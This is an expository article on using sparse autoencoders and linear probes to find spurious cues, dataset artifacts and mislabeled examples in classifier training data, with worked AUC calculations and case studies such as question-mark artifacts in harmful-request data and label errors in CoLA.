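# Sparse autoencoders for finding spurious correlations and mislabeled data, and for removing unlabeled confounds

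## Spurious cues, wrong labels and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that represents the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, as a few active units from a very large dictionary. People can often tell what a unit responds to, such as question marks or legal terminology. Researchers developed SAEs to study how language models work, and some found that the units also revealed faults in their data. Researchers now use SAEs to find artifacts and mislabeled examples in datasets. SAEs can also help remove an unwanted cue from a classifier when nobody has recorded which examples contain it.

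### Spurious cues, confounds and label noise

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, and it learns to do so from examples that somebody has already labeled. Any property that goes along with the label in those examples will help it. A spurious cue is a property that predicts the label in the data at hand although it is not what the label is there to record. MNLI, for instance, is a large collection of sentence pairs, each with a label for whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. According to Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. They define a spurious correlation as a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ for which

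$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y).$$

The inequality alone is too broad, because genuine evidence of a contradiction also satisfies it. Someone still has to judge that the attribute is irrelevant. *Probing the Probes* (2025) adds the missing condition that a spurious feature is not causally necessary for the concept it predicts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguish noise, spurious correlations and true signal by where each pattern holds. Noise holds only in the training examples. A spurious correlation also holds in fresh samples from the same source, but not in data from elsewhere, while true signal holds in both. An ordinary held-out test set comes from the same source as the training data, so it will not expose a spurious cue.

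A model also doesn't necessarily use every cue in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two similar language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI and found that BERT relied on cues for "contradiction" that did not affect RoBERTa.

A confound is a spurious cue correlated with the property that the label records. Suppose every nurse in a set of biographies is a woman and every professor is a man. A classifier for profession can get every training example right by detecting gender, because the labels fit gender as well as they fit profession. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built such a dataset in *Sparse Feature Circuits* and called it the ambiguous set. Their balanced set has equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors, so gender no longer predicts profession. Building a balanced set requires confound labels, which annotate each example for the confound (here, the person's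 gender).

In practice, confounds tend to come from how people assembled the data. The chest X-ray classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* did well on held-out images from their own dataset but lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. A drop that large suggests they relied on peculiarities of the data source rather than signs of disease.

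Label noise is a simpler fault in which some of the labels are wrong, as when an annotator marks an ungrammatical sentence as grammatical. It is common even in benchmark datasets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to find suspect labels in ten popular datasets, had people check them, and estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%. Experimenters often imitate label noise by flipping labels at random; Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, flipped up to half of them. Real mistakes need not be random. If an annotator misreads one kind of sentence every time, the wrong labels form a pattern that a classifier can learn.

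### Probes and AUC

The plainest supervised tool for the jobs above is a probe. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activation vector $x$. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on such vectors, usually by logistic regression:

$$p(\text{label}=1 \mid x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}x + c).$$

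The vector $\theta$ holds one weight for each number in $x$, $c$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $c$ until the probabilities fit the labels. A text has many tokens, so building a probe first requires reducing their vectors to one. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tried taking the last token's vector, the average over tokens, the maximum of each entry across tokens, and a weighted sum.

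Probes take little compute and work well, but they are hard to interpret. A linear probe is one direction in activation space, and if gender and profession coincide in the training data, that direction can be any mixture of the two. The proportions can't be read from the weights. High accuracy doesn't rule out reliance on the wrong feature, since *Probing the Probes* found that accurate linear probes often depend heavily on spurious features.

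Probes are usually scored by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Computing the AUC doesn't require a cutoff between "yes" and "no", but the result is only as reliable as the test data. A probe that detected only gender would have an AUC of 1.0 on fresh biographies of male professors and female nurses, and 0.5 on the balanced set.

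### How a sparse autoencoder works

Reading the cues off a network's individual neurons mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, which works because only a few features are present at any one time. SAEs are meant to recover those directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) extracted many interpretable ones from a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind current language models.

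An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors $d_j$ are the columns of the decoder's weight matrix, and $m$ is the size of the dictionary. Training minimizes, on average over many activations,

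$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The squared distance penalizes reconstruction error. The other term adds up the sizes of all entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ makes the code sparser but the reconstruction worse. This penalty also shrinks the activations that remain, and newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep only the $K$ largest entries for each input. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, at most 8 of 6,144 units can be active at once. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each unit.

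In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 units on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each SAE took about twelve hours to train on one high-end graphics processor. Many people don't need to train their own, because ready-made SAEs exist for several open models.

Each of these units is called a latent. A latent has an activation $z_j$ on every input and a direction $d_j$ in the model's activation space. A person can sort a dataset by the activation to see the examples where the latent is strongest, and can use the direction to change what the model computes. Ablation means setting a latent (or any other direction) to zero, or to its average value, so that later computation cannot use it.

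### Naming latents, and what the reconstruction misses

Tens of thousands of latents are too many to read by hand, so autointerp (automatic interpretation) uses a language model to describe them. In the version that Smith and colleagues used, the prompt contains texts on which the latent is most active, texts from each lower band of activation, and random texts on which it is inactive. The language model writes a description of what activates the latent, then estimates how active the latent will be on unseen texts. The description's score is the correlation between these estimates and the true activations.

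A good score does not establish what a latent means. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a famous latent from one of Anthropic's models. It estimates, from a published graph read by eye, that the name fits only the very strong activations, which are fewer than a tenth of the total. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a description as a hypothesis that needs testing on new texts, including near misses. A stronger reason for caution comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who froze parts of their SAEs at random values so that those parts could not learn. These SAEs still scored 0.87 on autointerp, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

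A readable latent now looks like rather weak evidence about the model's own concepts. The problem is milder when debugging a dataset, because the latent suggests a claim about the data that anyone can check there. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue along these lines in *Position* that once a latent has suggested a concept, a researcher can annotate the texts for that concept directly and set the latent aside. If the latent's name is misleading, the researcher then wastes only the effort of checking it.

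It is harder to compensate for a latent that the SAE never learned. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic activations built from a known list of features, most of them rare. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, yet still explained 71% of the variance in the activations. Finding no suspicious latent in an SAE is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

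The reconstruction error, $\epsilon = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the latents fail to capture. It made up 1–15% of the variance in the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, and it contains useful information. When Smith and colleagues trained probes for harmful requests on reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance fell by about 0.002 on test data from the same source, but by 0.048 on data from new sources. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that a classifier given only the error did about as well as one given the latents. They suspect that the sparsity penalty, by shrinking activations, leaves a faint copy of each feature in the error, though they did not test this.

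The error complicates ablation. Simply replacing $x$ with an edited reconstruction deletes $\epsilon$ along with the target, which mixes two effects. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping it. If $z'$ is the edited code and $D$ is the matrix whose columns are the $d_j$, the edited activation is

$$x' = x + D(z'-z).$$

This isolates the effect of the edit, but it also preserves any part of the cue contained in the reconstruction error. Ablating every latent whose description mentions gender can still leave some gender information in the activation.

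The error also affects prediction. An SAE probe is trained on latents instead of raw activations, usually on the few latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction contains strictly less information than the original, so a plain probe should do better when labeled data is plentiful. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) measures the gap on synthetic data with known features. Supervised probes reached an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as the best) of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Any advantage of SAEs must therefore come from being easier to interpret, or from settings where labels are too few or too poor for a plain probe to work well.

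### What "without labels" can mean

Training an SAE takes no labels, since the loss contains only activations and their reconstructions. But most applications of SAEs to datasets start from task labels, because the standard way to pick a few interesting latents out of tens of thousands is to compare their activations between two labeled classes. "Without labels" can therefore mean quite different things in different papers' descriptions of their methods.

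Often the missing labels are those for the confound. The biographies, for example, are labeled with professions but not gender. This limits the standard remedies. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods, and all but one need to know both the class and the confound of each example. SHIFT, the method of Marks and colleagues, replaces the confound labels with a person who reads latents and ablates the irrelevant ones, but it still needs the profession labels. UNMASK also avoids hand-made confound labels, but without an SAE. It has a language model propose surface patterns as small executable tests, and uses the test outcomes in place of the labels.

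In other work, the task labels exist, but an unknown share of them is wrong. A method has to learn from the labels in bulk while overruling particular ones. A plain classifier can also attempt this.

Sometimes a dataset has no labels at all, and the goal is to learn what its texts contain. A plain probe can't be trained without labels, so the natural alternatives to a sparse autoencoder are word counts, topic models, or a language model that reads samples and describes their contents.

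### Capability or convenience

By early 2025 the case for SAEs as classifiers had weakened considerably. Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain from SAE probes across 113 datasets, and Smith and colleagues, after a similar result on harmful requests, moved their team away from basic SAE research. Yet both groups had found the latents helpful for debugging data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Subhash and Josh, lead authors on the 113-dataset study, called interpretability-based tasks of this kind the best current case for SAEs, but conceded that plain methods had eventually reached similar results. This leaves open whether SAEs let people who work with datasets do things they cannot do with ordinary supervised tools, or only make the same work easier.

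The two answers call for different evidence. Showing a capability requires a task at which the baselines fail despite having the same information and comparable effort behind them. Showing convenience requires only saved effort, measured in hours or money, including the time or money spent training the SAE where no ready-made one exists. Subhash and Josh report that finding the faults was "considerably easier" with existing SAE tools. They also suggest that a capability might be found where the spurious cue is only the second or third most relevant latent. They doubt that their baseline, which looks at what a plain probe responds to most, would work there.

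Kantamneni and colleagues first found the faults through latents and then showed that a plain probe also leads to them, but by then they knew what to look for. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether they would have noticed one of their own artifacts with linear probes alone. Peng and colleagues argue more generally that the negative results concern concepts the researcher could name beforehand, whereas SAEs are strongest at finding concepts nobody had thought to specify. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when the target is known, and considering an SAE for discovery or where it has a demonstrated advantage in cost or precision. Discovery therefore looks like the promising use for SAEs, but none of this shows that other discovery tools would fail at it.

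## Finding dataset artifacts by reading a classifier's top latents

Some of the latents that differ most between two labeled classes will match what the label should record. Others may respond to punctuation, length or formatting, which is a reason to re-examine the data. Several research groups have found artifacts in their own datasets this way.

### Ranking, reading and checking

The researcher runs every example through the language model and encodes the activations with the SAE. As with plain probes, the researcher then combines the tokens of each text, here into one value per latent. Kantamneni and colleagues took the activation at the last token, while Bricken and colleagues also tried the maximum over the whole text. The next step is to rank the latents by how much their mean activation differs between the classes. If $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the two sets of examples and $z_{ij}$ is the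 activation of latent $j$ on example $i$, the latent's score is

$$s_j = \left| \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{i \in T_1} z_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{i \in T_0} z_{ij} \right|.$$

Kantamneni and colleagues used this score to choose the latents for their SAE probes. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared it with a penalized regression that keeps only a few latents, and the two gave similar results.

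The score reflects how strongly a latent is active as well as how often. If a latent has activation $a$ when a cue is present and zero otherwise, and the cue occurs in a fraction $p$ of one class and $q$ of the other, the score is $a|p-q|$. A latent with activation 40 on 30% of one class and 20% of the other scores 4. A latent with activation 4 on 80% and 20% scores 2.4, though it separates the classes much better. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) has the same problem in its ranking of latents, which compares prompts that evaluate a model with prompts from ordinary deployment. One top latent averaged 42.1 on the evaluation prompts and 36.1 on the others, so it ranked above a latent that averaged 6.15 and 1.30.

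It therefore makes sense to treat the ranking as a shortlist. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the top 128 latents to see which latent separated the classes best.

A single latent can reach a high AUC for a trivial reason. Suppose 80% of AI-written texts end in a period and only 20% of human texts do, and take a classifier that checks for the final period and nothing else. Now draw one text of each kind at random. In 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of draws only the AI text ends in a period, and the classifier orders the pair correctly. In 4% only the human text does, and the order is wrong. The other 32% are ties, which count half. The AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, from a classifier that ignores everything but the last character. For any cue of this yes-or-no kind,

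$$\text{AUC} = p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] = \frac{1+p-q}{2}.$$

The AUC depends only on the gap between the two rates, so a cue found in 60% of one class and none of the other also gives 0.8. A rare cue gives a low AUC even if it is perfectly reliable. For example, a cue that occurs in 10% of one class and never in the other gives 0.55, but a classifier with many inputs would still learn to use it.

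The quickest way to read a latent is through its autointerp description, but the description can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". They also had OpenAI's o1 judge the relevance of eight latents from their descriptions, for a task about whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", and then tested each latent on French translations. The latent that o1 ranked last, whose description was about laboratory equipment, did best, though with an AUC of only 0.65. Still, keeping just the latent that o1 ranked first improved results on shifted data in two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, so the descriptions carry some information.

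The last step is to check the suspected property in the raw data by counting how often it occurs in each class. In an SAE with 131,000 latents, some are likely to differ between classes by chance, especially when there are few examples, so the count should use examples that were not used in the ranking. UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava) has a good protocol for this, although its candidate patterns come from a language model instead of latents. It tests each pattern against each label, corrects for the number of tests, and keeps only the patterns that also hold up in a separate part of the data.

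A real difference between classes may not be a fault in the dataset. One latent in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues classified examples by their length. It had an AUC of 1.0 on a dataset whose labels record whether a text is short, where length is the right feature to use. The same latent reached about 0.99 on three news datasets, even though their labels record the topic. Its autointerp description, which mentions mathematical and programming notation, fits neither case.

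### Three artifacts

In the first well-known case, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts about biology from harmless ones. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test data included further synthetic sets and one set labeled "human". The researchers examined the latents with the largest coefficients in the SAE classifier and the examples that activated each one. This ranking differs slightly from ranking by the difference in means. One latent that counted strongly toward "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headers, which have no bearing on whether a request is harmful.

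The latent was active on 10–15% of prompts in three of the synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless. It is a fairly weak cue on its own. If the classes were equal in size and the latent never appeared on a harmful prompt, it would cover at most 30% of the harmless ones, for an AUC of 0.65. But the classifier depended on it. When Bricken and colleagues set the latent to zero and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic datasets and stayed about the same on the human one. This is roughly what one would expect if the cue came from how the synthetic prompts were produced, but it also means that removing the latent did not improve the classifier on human prompts. They also used the latent to build misleading text, which fooled both the SAE classifier and the plain one far more often than text built from raw activations.

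Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a probe that detects harmful intent in a user's request. They used requests from HarmBench as harmful examples and ordinary instructions from Alpaca as harmless ones. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the prompts and found that only Alpaca contained questions. A probe trained on this data could have learned to treat questions as safe and missed harmful requests phrased as questions. The formatting differed in other ways too, such as prompts that ended in brackets, so the team made it uniform before running its main comparison.

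Plain probes did better than SAE probes in that comparison. They had an AUC of 0.999 even on prompts from new sources with new jailbreaks (additions to a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training). SAE probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data but did worse on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues point out that the plain probes had benefited from the cleaning. Without it they would presumably have learned the same artifacts and generalized less well, so the result understates what SAEs contributed. This is a fair point, but the size of the benefit is unknown because we can only infer what the probes would have done without the cleaning. The benefit also isn't specific to SAEs, since any other method that found the artifacts would have helped just as much.

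In the human-versus-AI dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated texts by people from texts by ChatGPT with an AUC of 0.82. Its autointerp description was about statistical and numerical data, but the latent fired mostly on periods and other punctuation. They then checked the last token of each text and found that AI texts more often ended in a period and human texts more often ended in a space. If the latent were a yes-or-no detector, an AUC of 0.82 would require it to fire on one class more often than the other by 64 percentage points.

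This cue was unusually powerful because the probes used only the last token's activation. A plain probe scored 0.975 on the same data, so it must have used information beyond this one latent. Trimming the endings and retraining the probe would show how much of that score depended on them.

In all three cases, the two classes came from different sources or were written in different ways, and the latent detected a trace of that difference. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a later example from Anthropic's preference dataset, in which people choose the better of two AI responses. An SAE revealed that the rejected responses were longer than the chosen ones. The result depended on the SAE's design, as a new design that accounts for token order found latents relevant to safety, while an existing one seemed to find more random latents.

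Except for academic formatting, a few lines of code would confirm these cues, but someone had to think to look for them. It is therefore more useful to compare reading top latents with other ways of finding cues to check, and the classifier's accuracy is only indirectly relevant.

### The 113-dataset study

Kantamneni and colleagues nevertheless mostly studied accuracy. They collected 113 two-class datasets on questions such as whether a headline ran on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Their main experiments used activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference in means between the two classes. The baselines used the raw activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbors, boosted decision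 trees and small neural networks.

Trying many SAE probes and reporting the one that does best on the test data can easily make them look better than they are, because some will score well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a test they call the "quiver of arrows". It simulates a practitioner who trains every available method, picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and only then applies it to the test data. They ran this selection once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added. The change in test AUC measures what the practitioner gains from having SAEs.

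With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the selection picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and overall performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no average improvement with very unequal classes or with small training sets (the smallest had two examples), although a few meaningful latents might be expected to be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers when data is scarce. The tests with wrong labels were no more encouraging. On eight datasets where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression.

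The study also shows how much a positive result can depend on the baseline. Bricken and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes when they took the maximum of each latent over the text. They also took the maximum of each entry in the raw activation vectors, but a single entry usually means little by itself, so its maximum is not very informative. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, SAE probes limited to the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the maximum over tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine tokens, using learned weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that how tokens are combined can't explain every disagreement between studies, which also differ in their models, data and choice of latents.

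These results are rather discouraging for SAEs as classifiers. They are less relevant to debugging, where a latent that classifies badly is still useful if it leads someone to look at the last character of each text.

### Reading a plain probe instead

Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether a plain probe could have led them to the same cue. They applied the logistic regression trained on the human-versus-AI data to 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text from the Pile, a public corpus, and averaged its output for each distinct token. Most of the ten tokens with the highest averages contained a period, usually next to a quotation mark or a bracket. This points to the same artifact without using an SAE. They also found that logistic regression could replace the SAE in a case of wrong grammar labels.

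The method is to look at the inputs that produce the highest values, as people do with latents. It needs the same labels as the SAE ranking. The extra computation is one pass of the model over the 2.8-million-token corpus, which is a small job.

The list contained some noise. Its top entry was a marker for the start of a text, and the letter Q also ranked high. Someone who didn't already suspect punctuation might take longer to see the pattern than someone who did. The cue was also among the easiest to find, because it is visible in a single token. Academic formatting can appear in many wordings, so it is less clear that a list of tokens would reveal it. Kantamneni and colleagues could not test this because they had no access to Anthropic's data.

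They give two reasons why SAEs might still be worth using. One is that the tools already exist. The website Neuronpedia has descriptions and example texts for the latents of many public SAEs, so a researcher can look up a suspicious latent in seconds, which isn't possible with a new probe. Smith and colleagues note that the artifact is in the data, so someone planning to train a probe on a large model can look for artifacts using a smaller model that has public SAEs, even if the large one has none.

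This advantage comes mostly from someone else having already done the processing. A tool that runs any probe over a stored corpus and displays the top passages would remove much of the advantage. The ready-made descriptions also need checking, as the punctuation latent showed.

There is little evidence about how well other people do with such tools. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* describes one that ranks latents by a classifier's predictions and errors. For example, a user can look up the latents whose active examples are most often science articles that the classifier mistakes for business. Five doctoral students who worked on interpretability each spent half an hour exploring a news classifier with it. They generally found the rankings helpful, but some complained about latents they could not interpret, or whose behavior they could not reproduce with their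 own test sentences. Several wanted to see whole articles, because a snippet did not show whether the classifier or the label was wrong. The pilot had no comparison group, so it does not show whether the students would have learned as much from a plain probe or from reading misclassified articles.

UNMASK may be an even simpler alternative for finding surface cues, since it can express patterns like "ends in a period" and "contains a question mark". Running it on the human-versus-AI and harmful-intent data would show whether it ranks these cues near the top.

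### Cues behind the first one

The other reason is that a plain probe may miss a cue that ranks second or third. If the final period is the strongest cue and length the second, the plain probe's top tokens will all be periods, and length will stay hidden. A list of latents could show both.

The premise seems right, because a probe's direction need not resemble that of any single latent. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, the latent closest to the probe's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.198 with it (1 would mean they point the same way). The latents with large differences in mean activation were mostly formatting artifacts, which the probe alone would not have shown separately.

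An obvious response is to remove the probe's direction and train another probe. If $w$ is the first probe's direction, scaled to length 1, each activation becomes

$$x' = x - (w^{\top}x)\,w,$$

and a second probe trained on $x'$ cannot use $w$. One could read its top tokens, project again, and continue until no probe does better than chance. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced this procedure for a different purpose, which was to remove information such as gender from a model's representations. They called it iterative nullspace projection.

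Repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction is a seriously flawed way to list cues, because the first probe's direction is usually a mixture of cues, and so is whatever remains. Suppose AI texts end in a period more often and also tend to be longer, and the two properties have directions at right angles to each other. Suppose also that the class averages differ by 1.0 along the period direction and by 0.5 along the length direction. Depending on how much each property varies within a class, the first probe might have weights of 0.8 for the period and 0.6 for length. After that direction is removed, the only direction left in this plane has weights of 0.6 and −0.8. The classes still differ along it by 0.6 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, so a second probe would use it. The texts scoring highest on the second probe would end in periods and be short, and a reader might conclude that AI texts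 in this dataset are short, even though they tend to be longer.

The second probe may also find the same cue again. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, give an example with just two numbers. Let $S$ determine the label, let $N$ be unrelated noise, and suppose the representation is $(S + aN,\ N)$. A probe with weights $(1, -a)$ recovers $S$ exactly:

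$$(S + aN) - aN = S.$$

After that direction is projected out, what remains lies along $(a, 1)$, where the value is

$$a(S + aN) + N = aS + (1 + a^2)N.$$

Unless $a$ is zero, this still contains $S$, so a second probe succeeds even though there was only one cue. In Jin and colleagues' simulations with large samples, all 20 runs without such mixing stopped after one direction, while every run with mixing found at least two, at each of the five mixing strengths tested. They were criticizing the use of direction counts to measure how complex a concept is, but the same problem arises for anyone who treats each new direction as a new artifact.

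Experiments on gender in word representations support the same conclusion. Ravfogel and colleagues found that gender information occupied dozens to hundreds of directions, and warned that these are not necessarily as easy to interpret as the difference between "he" and "she". In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) instead removed the difference between the class averages. One such projection stopped a linear classifier from separating the classes, while the iterative method needed 10 to 15 rounds. Adding random projections to this single one reproduced the overall effects of those rounds, which suggests that many of the later directions had little to do with gender in particular.

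Their more efficient projection would be worse for finding a second cue because it makes the class averages identical, leaving no second difference in means to examine. In the example with periods and length, one projection would stop a linear probe from using either cue before anyone had learned about the length cue.

A better version would remove only the cue the researcher has identified and keep the rest of the probe's direction. After finding the punctuation artifact, the researcher can trim the endings from all the texts, compute new activations and train a new probe. If length is the next strongest cue, it should now have more influence on the top of the list. When a cue is hard to edit out of the text, a program can often still label it, and the researcher can use those labels to balance the classes. Each round requires training another probe and reading through ordinary text again,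 which is slower than reading a list of latents but feasible.

Nobody appears to have tried either version of this on the datasets above, so the claim that a plain probe would miss the second or third cue remains untested. Those cues might also be missing from the list of latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how an SAE can split one concept across several latents, so the second and third entries may only repeat the first. In the "living room" task, four of the eight latents given to o1 had descriptions about rooms or indoor spaces. To test the claim convincingly, researchers could plant several cues of different strengths in a dataset and have people who don't know the cues look for them, some using latents and others using repeated probes.

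## Finding mislabeled examples

A spurious cue appears as a difference between whole classes, but a wrong label affects a single example, so detecting it requires separate evidence of what the label should be. An SAE latent can supply this evidence because the SAE is trained without the dataset's labels. If a latent for ungrammatical text is strongly active on a sentence labeled grammatical, either the latent or the label is misleading, and the sentence should be checked.

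### Why a latent might resist wrong labels

A plain probe learns from the wrong labels along with the right ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the main model in the 113-dataset study, an activation vector has about 3,500 entries, while the probes had at most 1,024 training examples. With more entries than examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Regularization, which penalizes large weights, reduces this but doesn't rule it out. A classifier built on one latent has only a weight and a constant to adjust, so it can't memorize the labels of particular sentences.

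The labels still matter for choosing the latent, but random errors do little harm there. Suppose the classes are equal in size and a fraction $f$ of each has the opposite label. If a latent's true average activations in the two classes are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, the observed difference is

$$\big[(1-f)\mu_1 + f\mu_0\big] - \big[(1-f)\mu_0 + f\mu_1\big] = (1-2f)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

Label errors shrink every latent's difference by the same factor. With 30% of labels wrong, the factor is 0.4, and the ranking of latents stays the same apart from sampling noise. With 50% wrong, the factor is 0, so the latents can no longer be ranked.

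In theory, latents are most useful for finding errors that follow a pattern, because a plain probe can learn the pattern and miss the errors. If annotators mislabeled every sentence with a certain construction, a latent for ungrammatical text would still conflict with the labels on exactly those sentences, unless the errors were so common that a different latent matched the labels better.

A single-latent probe is too rigid to memorize wrong labels, but it also can't learn the parts of the true concept that its latent misses. Smith and colleagues found that such probes for harmful intent couldn't fit even their training set. On a list of conflicts between latent and label, correctly labeled examples that the latent misses look just like mislabeled ones.

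### The grammar case

The best-known example comes from CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. In an SAE with about a million latents, Kantamneni and colleagues found that latent 369585 separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.76 and appeared to respond to ungrammatical text. They looked at the sentences labeled grammatical that activated it most. The highest activation, 23.09, was on "I don't remember what all I said?" The next four had activations between 14 and 16 and included "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco." Many of the sentences seemed ungrammatical, which suggested that part of CoLA was mislabeled.

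Subhash and Josh described an early version of this work in a forum post a few months before the paper. The post also listed sentences that were labeled ungrammatical but did not activate the latent. Some, such as "Any lion is generally majestic", do look acceptable. But most speakers would reject another sentence on the list, "They persuaded it to rain", because the "it" of weather expressions can't be persuaded. The latent seems to miss violations of this kind, so its inactivity is weaker evidence that a sentence is grammatical than its activity is that a sentence is ungrammatical.

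To estimate how many labels were wrong, Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences and took the majority vote as the correct label. The majority vote differed from the CoLA label on 25% of the sentences. CoLA's creators had run a similar check with five doctoral students in linguistics, whose combined judgments differed from 13% of the labels.

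The team then trained three classifiers on the original labels. One used only latent 369585, another was a "dense" SAE probe with 128 latents, and the last was a logistic regression on the raw activations. On held-out sentences, all three classifiers and the original labels matched the vote about equally often. On the disputed sentences, where the vote contradicted CoLA, the single latent was the most accurate, followed by the dense SAE probe, with logistic regression considerably behind. In the forum post, Subhash and Josh suggested that this was because the single latent can't overfit to wrong labels.

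### What equal accuracy implies

Since the vote contradicted a quarter of the labels, the original labels have an accuracy of 0.75, and the classifiers must be close to that too. If $a$ is a classifier's accuracy on the disputed quarter and $b$ its accuracy on the rest, then

$$0.25a + 0.75b \approx 0.75.$$

At a fixed overall accuracy, a higher score on the disputed sentences therefore requires a lower one on the others. In a hypothetical case where a quarter of the sentences are disputed and overall accuracy is 75%, a classifier that gets 60% of the disputed sentences right must get about 80% of the rest right, because 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.75. If it gets only 20% of the disputed sentences right, it must get about 93% of the rest right.

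For finding errors, it helps to turn these accuracies into flags. A classifier flags a sentence when its answer differs from the CoLA label. With only two possible labels, every flag on a disputed sentence is correct by the standard of the vote, and every flag elsewhere is a false alarm. For 1,000 sentences, 250 of them disputed, the illustrative numbers give:

| Accuracy on disputed sentences | Accuracy on the rest | Overall accuracy | Correct flags | False alarms |
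|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the original labels) | 100% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 93.3% | 75% | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 80% | 75% | 150 | 150 |

Half of each classifier's flags are correct, and this doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Compared with the original labels, each correct flag adds one right answer and each false alarm removes one. If a classifier has the same overall accuracy as the original labels, it must therefore produce as many correct flags as false alarms.

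The latent therefore scored higher on the disputed sentences because it flagged more sentences, at about the same precision. A list in which half the flags are correct is still useful, since random checking would find errors in a quarter of cases. But logistic regression could also produce a longer list with a lower cutoff for flagging sentences. A fair comparison would take the same number of flags from each method and count the mislabeled sentences among them. It should also cover the top of each list, where a reviewer would start.

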